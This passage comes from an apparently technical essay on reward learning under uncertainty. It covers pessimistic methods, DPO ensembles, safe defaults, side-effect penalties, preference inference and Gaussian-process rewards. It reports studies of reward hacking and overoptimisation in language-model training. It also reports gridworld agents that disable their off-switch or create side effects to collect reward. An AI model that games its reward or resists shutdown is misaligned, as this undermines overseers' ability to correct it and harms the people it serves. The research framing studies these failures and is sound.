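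The earlier example with three options shows why. People compared the first option with the third only once, and that comparison wrongly favoured the third. Under a N(0,1) prior on the gap, the third option's estimated reward is 0.40 above the first's, with a standard deviation of 0.90, so a policy that follows the estimate picks the wrong option. The lower bound, two standard deviations below the estimate, is −1.4, so a policy that follows it picks the first option. This works because the calculation measures rewards relative to the first option, a choice that a later section examines.

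Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, use a measure of coverage called single-policy concentrability. In a single situation it is

C = Σ π(y)² / π_data(y)

where π is the policy we would like to match and π_data(y) is how often response y appears in the data. Suppose the recordings show going round in 90% of cases, passing close in 9% and reaching across in 1%. For a policy that always passes close, C is 1/0.09, or about 11. A method without pessimism needs the data to cover every policy, including one that always reaches across, for which C is 100. The required amount of data is proportional to C, so the pessimistic guarantee needs about a ninth as much here. If no recording shows reaching across, the guarantee for passing close still holds, while the guarantee that depends on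 every policy disappears.

A pessimistic system still needs feedback about good behaviour. If the best behaviour never appears in the data, C is infinite for that policy, and under the theory a cautious system can still do much worse. The robot that avoids a pot of gold is an example of this.

### Pessimism without a separate reward model

Barla and colleagues say that earlier pessimistic methods with strong guarantees are rarely practical for large language models, partly because they compute uncertainty from formulas like the one for the Bayesian last layer. They propose a version of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO works because the KL-regularised optimal policy determines the reward, up to a constant, as β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Every policy therefore implies a reward, and DPO adjusts the policy so that its implied reward predicts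 people's choices.

The PEPO method splits the comparisons into equal parts and trains a separate DPO policy on each, with a small adjustment that makes the implied reward gaps more conservative. It then corrects for differences in the zero points of the policies' implied rewards, gives each response the lowest probability that any policy assigns to it, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. This applies the worst-case rule to the implied rewards.

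Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator also took minimums, which in the earlier example were 0.70 for going round, 0.05 for passing close and 0 for reaching across. It asked for help with the remaining probability of 0.25. If we leave out the zero-point correction, PEPO would instead rescale the minimums to about 0.93, 0.07 and 0, so that they sum to 1. In practice, it samples a response from one policy, accepts it with a probability that depends on the minimum, and samples again if the response is rejected. This takes longer the more the policies disagree. Barla and colleagues suggest that a system could answer "I do not know" after too many rejections.

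They prove that PEPO's shortfall against any comparison policy is at most proportional to

√(C × exp(R) × |X| × |Y|² / N)

up to logarithmic and smaller factors. Here R is the largest possible reward, |X| is the number of situations, |Y| is the number of possible responses and N is the number of comparisons. If R is 10, the exponential alone multiplies the data requirement by about 22,000. A language model also has far too many possible responses for the bound to give a useful number. The researchers call extending the result beyond small, finite problems the most important open question.

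The experiments differ from the theorem in other ways. For one situation with three responses and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem uses 19 policies, but the experiments used two or three because splitting the data further made each policy worse. The main experiments also applied the minimum to each token instead of each whole response, which made generation faster.

The results are still encouraging. On a benchmark of user instructions, ordinary DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then fell. With a large enough ensemble, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off. Choosing the DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss did not solve the problem, because that checkpoint was worse than the best one available. The table compares the win rates of DPO, PEPO and two other methods designed to limit overoptimisation, each at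 its best epoch.

| Starting model | PEPO | DPO with a χ² penalty | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so the differences are probably real for these tests. The rival methods' guarantees rely on knowing how the responses in the dataset were generated, but here a mixture of other language models wrote them. Barla and colleagues expect the gap to narrow when the starting model writes the responses. The results also come from the best epoch, and in practice a developer without access to the benchmark would not know when to stop training.

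### Errors that every model shares

An ensemble protects only against errors on which its members differ. If all five of the robot's reward models had scored reaching across at 4, their variance would be zero and the pessimistic score would be 4 at every β. At β = 0.5, the robot would then reach across the shelf in 95% of runs, the same rate as with a single model.

In 2023, Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested the mean, the worst case and the variance penalty on ensembles of reward models, and found that the pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. The same year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking, as their paper's title puts it, because the members can share the same failures. Hahami and colleagues report that in those experiments the worst-case rule could do worse than the mean when the ensemble was too small or its members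 too alike.

The members are likely to share errors because they learn from the same comparisons and often use the same frozen network. If people tended to choose longer answers, every member can learn that length is good. Adding members would make the ensemble's estimate more precise without removing that mistake. The same happens if the frozen network's features leave out whatever makes the heirloom fragile.

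In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to make the reward model less likely to learn such shortcuts. Their reward is a sum of up to 1,024 products. In each product, one factor measures how strongly a response shows some feature, and the other measures how much that feature counts across all responses. The factors can't be negative, and the prior and the network's design push many of them toward zero. This amounts to a sparse prior on what people value. The model represents uncertainty about both sets of factors, but the paper doesn't describe lowering the reward to account for that uncertainty during policy training. Any protection therefore comes from a more conservative estimate of the reward.

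With 40,000 training comparisons and a small Gemma model, the sparse model chose the better response in 72.5% of RewardBench comparisons, against 64.5% for a standard reward model and 65.2% for an ensemble. With 400,000 comparisons, the figures were 73.2%, 68.2% and 67.0%, so the ensemble did slightly worse than a single model. The strongest alternative, which limits how much information the reward model keeps about each response, came within about a percentage point of the sparse model with 40,000 comparisons and half a point with 400,000. The sparse model helped most when feedback was scarce or unreliable. Trained on 1,000 comparisons, it matched a standard model trained on 20,000.

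It also reduced the bias toward length. On a set of hard comparisons, in which the worse response is longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. But the model's accuracy on those comparisons rose by only 2.7 points, to about 36%, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing. A policy trained on this reward could still increase its score by adding length and formatting.

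In a separate test, Duan and colleagues generated many responses, kept the one with the highest proxy score and checked it against a gold reward model. They report that the standard model showed overoptimisation as selection became stronger, while their model's scores continued to agree with the gold score. This is the most direct evidence that the method helps, though the gold model is only a substitute for human judges.

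Duan and colleagues' reinforcement learning results are weaker than their paper suggests. They trained two language models with their reward and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the starting models, but the individual scores in their table give about 7.5 and 0.2. One trivia benchmark, on which the first model's accuracy rose from 33% to 72%, accounts for about two thirds of the 7.5-point gain. The second model had a slightly higher average when trained with a baseline labelled SK, apparently the original Skywork reward model, than with the new method (62.8% against 62.3%). The benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, so scores could change for reasons other than overoptimisation.

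Two people with doctoral training then compared 50 pairs of responses from the first trained model and the model it started from. On average, they preferred the trained model in 51% of pairs and the starting model in 31%, and called the rest ties. But one preferred the starting model in 42% of pairs and the other in 20%. GPT-4.1, judging a larger set, preferred the trained model in 50% of cases and the starting model in 22%. Neither comparison included a model trained on an ordinary reward model, and such a model might have improved just as much.

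## Which default is safe?

In the examples so far, going round the heirloom's shelf has always scored 0. That zero point was a choice, because feedback determines only the differences between rewards. Within each sampled reward function, moving the zero point adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't change what a robot that maximises expected reward does. But the amount can differ between reward functions, and this can change what a pessimistic robot does.

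Suppose the robot has sampled two reward functions. Crossing the shelf is 1 point better than going around it under one function and 9 points worse under the other.

| Option scored at 0 | Going round, worst case | Crossing, worst case | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going round | 0 | −9 | Go round |
| Crossing | −1 | 0 | Cross |

In the general case Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the designer sets the features of one of two actions to zero, so that action scores 0 under every sampled reward function. A worst-case planner chooses it unless the other action is better under all of them. The zero values of features are usually arbitrary, so a designer could send the robot's arm across the shelf by accident. Subtracting two standard deviations has the same flaw. If crossing is the zero point, then under the earlier belief (a 95% chance that crossing gains 1 point and a 5% chance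 that it loses 9), going round scores about −4.9 and crossing scores 0, so the robot crosses.

### Three reference points

When a pessimistic robot is very uncertain, it falls back on whatever scores 0 under every reward function, so choosing a reference point means choosing a default. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points, including the robot's initial state and its average behaviour in training. If the initial state scores 0, the robot tries to stay there. If the average training behaviour scores 0, it tries to repeat what it would have experienced in training.

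The remaining option compares each trajectory with all the others. For each sampled set of weights w, the planner subtracts

c(w) = log ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ

from the reward of every trajectory ξ. This constant is a soft version of the best reward available under w, so the score roughly measures how far a trajectory falls short of the best one. With only the two routes above, the worst score is −1.3 for going round and −9 for crossing. The robot goes round, although the designer named neither route as the default.

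Training behaviour worked best as the default in their simulated grids, though they report this preliminary comparison only as a chart. They think it worked because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route even with lava present. They expect the right default to depend on the situation. For example, a household robot whose owner has just moved may have no familiar route to follow.

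### Five candidate defaults

Doing nothing is safe if things are going well without the system and nobody depends on it. A robot that stays in its cupboard can't break an heirloom. But a nurse robot that does nothing when a patient needs insulin could kill the patient.

*Stopping* interrupts something the system has already begun, which limits the damage from a bad plan and gives people time to step in. But a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway puts its passengers in danger. To stop safely, it has to reach the hard shoulder first, so it still needs to know something about what people want.

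The argument for *keeping the present state* is that although a chore is a request to change the house, most possible changes to it are undesirable (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019, *Learning preferences by looking at the world*). But the world also changes without the robot, and a robot that tried to keep a kitchen exactly as it found it would stop the family from eating dinner.

*Imitating people* gets useful work done in ways that people already accept. An imitator still has to guess in situations it has never seen, which is why the robot's imitation policy gave reaching across the shelf a 1% chance. Copying can also be harmful when the robot differs from the person. For example, the owner may lean on a glass table that would crack under a heavy robot. A related default is to let the person decide each time. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026)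 credits Vanessa Kosoy with proposing as a baseline the performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. Delegating is a good default only if the person is available and can decide in time.

*The pretrained model* is the usual default for language models. Developers can test it before reinforcement learning begins, and its ordinary responses are mostly harmless. But it learned to predict what people write, whether or not it is true. If many people stated the wrong dose of a medicine, the model may repeat the error, and a KL penalty makes the error harder to train away. Marklund and colleagues also discuss a definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and others, under which a policy is reward hacking if it does better than a reference policy on the proxy reward but worse on the true reward. They object that a policy can do worse than a good reference policy and still be beneficial. A policy can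 also improve on a bad reference policy and still do harm.

### Side-effect penalties

Some methods penalise a system for changing its surroundings too much, without asking which changes people mind. These methods still contain a default. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

task reward − λ × (deviation of the current state from a baseline state)

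where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The designer has to choose the baseline and a way to measure deviation. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A robot that must never do anything irreversible can't break eggs for an omelette. With a suitable λ, the robot breaks the eggs, because the omelette is worth a lot, but walks round a vase, because the shortcut saves only a little time.

One way to measure deviation is by how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. This measure reaches its maximum as soon as the robot does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose *relative reachability*, which measures how much harder each possible state is to reach now than from the baseline, and averages the losses. Each broken vase makes more states unreachable, which increases the penalty.

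Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the robot's ability to achieve other goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the robot a set of auxiliary reward functions and uses

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

where Qᵢ is the most that the robot could earn under auxiliary reward i after taking an action in state s. Suppose the auxiliary goals are tidying the floor, dusting the heirloom and moving it to the window. If the robot does nothing for now, it could still earn 8, 5 and 7 points from them. If it breaks the heirloom, it could earn 8, 0 and 0. The change is 12 points out of 20, so the penalty is 0.6λ. The shortcut is worth 1 point, so the robot goes round if λ is above about 1.7.

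A robot might avoid damaging an heirloom that nobody told it to value if it is penalized for changing its ability to pursue other goals. The idea is that goals overlap, so a robot that keeps its options open for arbitrary goals probably keeps them open for the correct one too. In small gridworlds, five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects. But the penalty weight, λ, is hard to set because it depends on the scale of the task reward. In those gridworlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the episode, along with every chance to earn auxiliary reward, so the agent never finished its task when λ was above 1.

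### How the baseline goes wrong

Each baseline rests on an assumption about why the world is in good order. With the *starting state* as the baseline, the designer assumes that someone has already arranged things well. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt toward a customer. Agents that used this baseline with relative reachability or AUP's measure knocked the sushi off the belt to prevent the customer from eating it, which would be irreversible.

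With an *inaction* baseline, the agent compares the present with what would have happened if it had never acted. It no longer receives a penalty when the customer eats. But if its task is to rescue a vase from the belt, it receives a penalty for as long as the vase is intact, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not acted. So after collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to break.

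A *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The penalty for rescuing the vase applies only once, so the agent has no reason to put it back. This baseline can fail if doing nothing would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where inaction at any moment leads to a crash. Since the crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define such a baseline for every task.

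Turner and colleagues tested variants of AUP on five gridworld problems. All the variants avoided wedging a crate in a corner and bumping into a person, while an agent with no penalty did both. The table shows which agents behaved correctly on the other three problems.

| Agent | Leaves its off-switch alone | Doesn't put the vase back | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
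| AUP, starting-state baseline | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalising only losses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | Yes | Yes |

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. Disabling the switch is a gain, since the agent can then achieve more than if people shut it down. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains also makes it harder for the agent to bring about improvements. Their off-switch results differed in that agents with a starting-state baseline left the switch alone.

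The successful version of AUP also had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version without such a model disabled the switch, because comparing single steps misses delayed effects. For example, if the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with a discount of 0.996 per step, staying on is worth 250. But disabling the switch two steps before a shutdown incurs a penalty of only 1 before scaling.

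*Conservative Agency* leaves the designer to find λ by trial and error. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to other scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee helps when people can recover from mistakes, but it is less reassuring if a single failure is irreversible.

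*AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, objects to the whole approach as "syntactic". In both conveyor-belt tests, an object is moving toward an irreversible change. The robot should save the vase and leave the sushi, but only because people like eating sushi and dislike broken vases. The post suggests that a system should learn what usually happens in similar situations, on the assumption that the world is going adequately without it. Its author expects the result to be far too conservative at first. For example, an AI surgeon that tried to keep outcomes typical might hurt its patients to bring their pain after surgery up to the usual level.

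### What the present state reveals

The condition of a room can be evidence about what people want. Suppose the owner has dusted around the porcelain heirloom for years. It would have had a 95% chance of surviving if she cared about it, and a 10% chance if she didn't. Finding it intact raises the robot's probability that the heirloom matters from 5% to 33%. The expected reward of crossing falls from 0.5 to −2.3, so even a robot that maximises expected reward goes round.

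Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. For each candidate reward function, it considers everything a person called Alice might have done before the robot arrived. It then adds up the probabilities of the histories that end in the state the robot sees:

P(present state | r) = Σ P(history | r), over all histories that end in the present state

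The algorithm finds the MAP estimate of Alice's reward under a Gaussian prior and adds it to the reward the designer wrote, with a tuned weight. The researchers compared the algorithm with two side-effect penalties in small gridworlds.

| Test | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | Inference from the present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase near Alice's route | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
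| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Replace the train's battery without being told to | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot with a penalty for changed features broke the train to stop it moving. Neither penalty could lead the robot to pick apples, since a penalty only discourages change. The robot using the inference method inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice had been picking apples. It also wrongly inferred that she disliked batteries, because one was missing and the train was running.

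The faraway vase's survival revealed nothing about Alice's wishes because she would never have walked near it, so the robot broke it. When the researchers didn't tell the robot where Alice had started, it considered histories in which she would have passed the vase, and avoided it. Similarly, the heirloom's 5% would stay at 5% if the owner kept the heirloom in a locked cabinet.

The robot also needs to know how long Alice has been acting. If it overestimates this, it still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that Alice avoids breaking it. But it may stop picking apples, because it would infer that someone who picked only two in 100 steps doesn't want them much.

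Krakovna and colleagues expect the method to interfere with natural changes, because it takes the starting state as its baseline. It did not interfere with the toy train, because the robot's model included the train moving by itself, so the train's position was no evidence about Alice. The method needed a correct model of how the world works and features that the researchers wrote by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models and reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single state. That state came from a policy that was already optimal for the skill, so it was much more informative than the state of an ordinary living room.

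Even with perfect models, the method would miss preferences that have not affected the state of the world. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which people want in the atmosphere but did not put there. The inferred reward also tends to favour leaving everything as it is, which conflicts with almost any task.

### Baseline and orthogonal value

To compare defaults, we need to know how bad a bad outcome is. Marklund and colleagues propose a scale with two reference values, both measured by the designer's true reward. *Baseline value*, V₀, is the expected total reward if nobody deploys the system. Anything below it is harmful. *Orthogonal value*, V₁, is the expected total reward if the world follows a course unrelated to what people want. More precisely, that course is independent of the true reward and has the simplest possible description. For any η between 0 and 1, performance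 V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ ηV₁ + (1 − η)V₀

In the computer game Minecraft, for example, players build cities out of blocks. A short program can describe a world of random blocks or a world of empty air, but neither contains anything the players built. Orthogonal value therefore represents the loss of nearly everything they achieved. It is still better than the worst case, in which a malicious system builds whatever they hated most. Marklund and colleagues chose orthogonal value because the usual worry about misaligned AI is that it destroys things people value while pursuing something else.

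They also calculate the two values for a small gridworld in which people gradually improve their situation. Baseline value is about 7.8 and orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the present state being good, and 3.7 comes from further improvements people would make. A system that froze this world in its present state would therefore score about 4.1, which is 47% of the way from baseline value to orthogonal value. The exact figure depends on the numbers they chose, but the example shows that keeping the present state can be a much worse default than leaving people alone.

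The definition also distinguishes a system that does nothing from one that was never deployed. Without the nurse robot, the hospital would have had a human nurse on duty, so once the hospital relies on the robot, the robot's inaction can push performance far below the baseline. Doing nothing is therefore safest before people depend on a system, and a designer who plans to use inaction as a default needs to keep a substitute ready.

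Because the scale uses expected values, it can hide rare disasters. Suppose the baseline value is 10 and the orthogonal value is 0. A system with a 90% chance of scoring 12 and a 10% chance of losing everything and scoring 0 averages 10.8. That is above the baseline, so the system is not catastrophic at any level under the definition.

### Whose status quo?

Real places reflect the wishes of the people who had the money and authority to shape them. If a town hall has steps and no ramp, a robot might infer that people like steps, even though wheelchair users wanted a ramp and had no power to build one. A default that protects the status quo therefore favours people whose wishes have already been met. Marklund and colleagues call it contrived to suppose that the world starts out near its worst state and that human activity makes it worse, but this may be a fair description for people whom existing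 arrangements badly harm.

A defender of the status quo can reply that a default applies only until someone asks for something else. If the council asks for a ramp, the robot weighs that request against the penalty for changing the entrance, just as it weighed the omelette against the eggs. The robot can still build the ramp later if it leaves the steps alone for now, but if it demolishes the entrance on a guess about fairness, it might guess wrong. Turner and colleagues' argument for keeping options open applies here, because those options let the robot pursue goals that nobody has told it about yet. Shah and colleagues also suggest modelling an environment as the work of several people with different goals, so that the robot preserves only what they all care about.

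This reply works only if the people left out can give feedback and the robot's designers listen to it. Combining the preferences of several people doesn't help someone who had no part in shaping the place. In this example, waiting also hurts the wheelchair users, who can't get into the building until somebody asks for the ramp.

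## What if human values have no simple parametric form?

Until now the household robot's reward has been a weighted list, with one weight for speed, another for disturbing the heirloom and perhaps a few more. Statisticians call such a model parametric, because a fixed, finite set of numbers determines it. The robot can learn this kind of model from little feedback, because a list of ten features has only ten weights, and a weight learned in the living room applies in the bedroom too. But what people want from a tidy home may not fit a list that a designer can write down.

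### Missing features

If the designer's list of features includes speed but nothing about touching ornaments, every reward function the robot considers gives the same score whether or not the arm touches the heirloom. The robot then has no uncertainty about whether touching it is bad, so pessimistic rules can't help. This is worse than having a weight for ornaments but no feedback about it. In the earlier examples, that weight stayed at its prior, with a standard deviation of 1, and a pessimistic rule could act on the uncertainty.

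Feedback about the heirloom then changes the wrong weight. Suppose the owner picks the faster recording in three ordinary comparisons, and prefers a slow detour to a fast reach across the shelf in three more. With b = 1 and N(0,1) priors, a robot whose only feature is speed gets three answers in favor of speed and three against, so it estimates the weight on speed at zero. A robot with both features estimates about 0.29 for speed and −0.99 for disturbing the heirloom, so it goes round the shelf and still works quickly everywhere else.

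Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, measured how much a hand-written list of features can miss. They asked 15 licensed drivers to compare pairs of paths that a simulated car might take while another car changed lanes. Their list had four features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. A small neural network learned a fifth feature from 70 of each driver's answers, and 30 more answers were used to choose among training runs. On 75 new comparisons, the fifth feature improved the predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the original list already predicted best.

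The designers still chose the network's inputs, which were mainly the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car. If a passenger hates driving beside lorries, no function of those inputs can represent that dislike.

### Gaussian-process rewards

A *nonparametric prior* is a prior over whole functions, so the designer doesn't have to say in advance whether the reward function is straight, curved or more irregular. The most common choice is a *Gaussian process*, which Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) define in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* as a distribution over functions in which any finite set of function values has a joint Gaussian distribution.

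The designer supplies two things. The prior mean m is the reward the robot expects before any feedback. The *kernel* k(x, x′) sets how strongly the rewards of two situations, x and x′, vary together. A common kernel is

k(x, x′) = s² × exp(−(distance between x and x′)² / (2ℓ²))

where s² is the prior variance and ℓ is the *length scale*, the distance over which rewards tend to stay similar. Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, set out the general formulas for updating such a prior. For a constant prior mean and a single observed reward y at position 0, with noise variance v, they reduce to

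estimate at x = m + k(x, 0) × (y − m) / (s² + v)

variance at x = s² − k(x, 0)² / (s² + v)

Suppose the owner gives a reward of 2 for tidying around the plastic vase, and call that situation position 0. The prior variance and the length scale are both 1, and the noise variance is 0.1.

| Distance from position 0 | Estimate, prior mean 0 | Estimate, prior mean −5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
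| 0 | 1.82 | 1.36 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.10 | −1.14 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −4.14 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.02 | −4.93 | 1.00 |

At distance 3, the observation has almost no effect, so the robot's estimate falls back to the prior mean and its uncertainty returns to the prior level. A prior mean of 0 therefore makes the robot treat unfamiliar situations as neutral, while a mean of −5 makes it treat them as bad.

The kernel determines which situations count as familiar. If the length scale were 3 instead of 1, the estimate at distance 3 would be 1.10 under the first prior, and a single rating of the vase would make the robot optimistic about quite different objects. The designer also has to choose which features to include when measuring distance. A description that includes material and age might place the porcelain heirloom 3 units from the vase. A description limited to height and width might place it only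 0.2 units away, and the robot would then estimate its reward at 1.78 with a standard deviation of 0.36. Because material and age are missing, the heirloom would look familiar, and even a robot that subtracts two standard deviations from its estimate would go ahead.

When the distances are sensible, a Gaussian process works well with pessimism, because it becomes more uncertain as situations become less familiar. With a prior mean of 0, subtracting two standard deviations from its estimate gives 1.2 at the vase, −0.5 at distance 1 and −2.0 at distance 3.

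People usually compare options instead of rating them, and the formulas above are not exact for comparisons. Researchers therefore approximate the posterior over reward functions, either by fitting a Gaussian around the most probable one (the Laplace approximation) or by drawing samples.

### From mini-golf to personal driving styles

Benavoli and Azzimonti credit Chu and Ghahramani (2005) with the first Gaussian-process method for preferences. By 2012, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* had extended the idea to demonstrations, on the grounds that a linear reward may be unreasonable in many practical problems and that linear methods depend heavily on which features the modeller chooses.

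Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, tested the approach with a real robot playing a form of mini-golf. Each of ten users privately gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot did not know where the targets were and had to learn to judge a shot by its speed and angle alone. A reward linear in speed and angle always reaches its maximum at an extreme, so a hard shot to the far left can score highest, but a moderate shot toward the middle cannot.

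Each method learned from 15 comparisons per user. The active methods chose questions whose answers the robot couldn't predict but the user could give easily.

| Method | Correct predictions | User's rating of the final shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Linear reward, active questions | 62% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |

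The differences are statistically significant by the researchers' test, but each user answered only five test questions, so a difference of 12 percentage points is about six answers out of 50. The task also suited the Gaussian process, since the linear model could not represent a preference for a middle target. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster and the Gaussian process eventually caught up, so flexibility requires extra feedback when the simple formula is right. Bıyık and colleagues also note that computation becomes heavy with many features, and that people still have to design those features.

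Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, so the team set the reward of one arbitrary situation to zero. As they say, this doesn't harm predictions of choices. But their kernel also makes the robot certain about the reward in that situation, so a pessimistic planner would tend to fall back on it.

Theiner and colleagues use other people's behaviour as the default. They first model how a range of drivers drive, and then write one passenger's reward as

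passenger's reward = estimate from other drivers + correction

The correction is a Gaussian process with mean zero, learned from the passenger's comparisons. Where the passenger has expressed no preference, the estimate returns to what drivers generally do. The system tunes five settings that govern how sharply the car accelerates, brakes and turns. A method that learned from comparisons alone needed 10 to 15 of them to match what this model achieved with none. Each comparison takes two drives, so this model saves 20 to 30 drives.

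The experiment simulated the passenger from one driver's recorded trajectories and ran only five trials. A passenger with unusual needs, such as a painful back, might start further from a good estimate and would have to correct the default through comparisons.

Even a flexible reward function may be unable to represent a person's preferences. If the owner prefers fast tidying to thorough tidying, thorough to quiet, and quiet to fast, no reward function can reproduce her choices, because the reward for fast tidying would have to be higher than itself. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe models that take two options at once and predict which one a person prefers, and others that represent a person as having several conflicting rewards. The two-option models can fit circular preferences, but they need a lot of data to learn even that preferences are usually consistent, so they are poorly suited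 to scarce feedback.

### What a flexible prior still assumes

With enough data, a sufficiently open-minded prior can lead a learner to the truth. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the posterior converges on the true theory if the learner has a countable set of theories, the true one has positive prior probability, no two theories predict the same data, and the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

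Priors over functions usually break the second condition, because they give each individual function zero probability and give positive probability only to neighbourhoods of similar functions. David Freedman showed in 1963 that giving positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth does not guarantee that Bayesian inference converges to it.

An invented example shows how it can go wrong. The robot has to learn how many toys lie on the floor each morning, and any number is possible. Its prior includes theories that come arbitrarily close to the truth, but each sets a maximum number of toys. It also includes one wrong theory with no maximum. Every unusually messy morning rules out more of the good theories. Others with higher maximums remain, but if the prior gives them little enough weight, the robot becomes ever more certain of the wrong theory. In 1986, Persi Diaconis and Freedman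 found similar failures in the ordinary task of estimating the centre of a set of noisy measurements.

One standard reply is a theorem by Joseph Doob, which implies that a learner's own prior gives probability zero to the truths on which it would fail. This reassures only someone who thinks the truth is a typical draw from that prior. The other reply, which is more useful in practice, is a 1965 result by Lorraine Schwartz. She showed that the posterior settles near the truth if the prior gives positive probability to theories with a small KL divergence from the truth and the data can rule out theories further away. In the toy example, each good theory has an infinite divergence from the truth because it gives probability zero to some mornings that can happen. Designers can choose priors that avoid this.

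A tiny change to the prior might also reverse the conclusion. Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan reported in 2015 that Bayesian inference can be this brittle. Suppose the owner judges 100 separate pairs of recordings, and one recording in each pair is truly 1 point better. At b = 1 she picks the better one about 73% of the time, so even the true reward function gives her exact answers a combined probability of only about 5 × 10⁻²⁶. A contrived reward function that scores whichever recording she picked far above the other, and also gives a high reward for smashing heirlooms, gives the same answers a probability close to 1. Even if its prior weight is only 10⁻²⁰ and the true function has nearly all the rest, after her answers it is about 200,000 times as probable as the true function.

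But nobody could have written the contrived function without knowing her answers. If a designer divided the same weight among contrived functions, one for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, the matching one would have far too little weight to matter. The result also depends on what counts as a tiny change. If the change only multiplies each reward function's prior probability by a factor near 1, the posterior barely changes.

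Owhadi and his co-authors also found that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. In the example, no reward function can give the answers a probability above 1, so a contrived function with a prior weight well below 10⁻²⁶ has a negligible effect. For exact measurements of a continuous quantity, the likelihood is a probability density, which has no upper limit.

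For a robot with scarce feedback, the table of Gaussian-process estimates is a more practical warning than either theorem, because it doesn't rely on contrived functions or infinite data. Two reasonable-looking priors gave estimates of 0.02 and −4.93 for the same situation.

### Simplicity priors

Another way to avoid choosing features or a kernel is to consider every reward function that a computer program can calculate, and to give shorter programs higher prior weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed this kind of prior in the 1960s. Cohen and colleagues' idealised imitator used one that gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

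Every computable reward function then has a nonzero prior probability, and the set of programs is countable, as Bengio and colleagues' theorem requires. But the theorem also requires that no two theories predict the same data. If two programs predict the same answers about tidying speed and differ only on the heirloom, no number of those answers will change the ratio of their probabilities, which depends only on their lengths.

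That ratio is unlikely to protect the heirloom. A program for "tidy fast" is shorter than one for "tidy fast, but leave the porcelain figure alone". If the exception takes 20 extra bits, the prior odds against it are about a million to one. The 5% in the earlier examples corresponds to an exception of about four bits. If human values consist largely of exceptions like this, a preference for short programs systematically leaves them out.

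Program length also depends on the programming language. Changing the language might make one reward function's program 10 bits shorter relative to another's, which multiplies its odds by about 1,000. A large dataset can outweigh this, but the owner's three picks changed the odds between speed and thoroughness by a factor of only about 400. No computer can do exact inference with this prior. The next section covers whether simplicity can separate what people value from their mistakes.

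### The most cautious plausible theory

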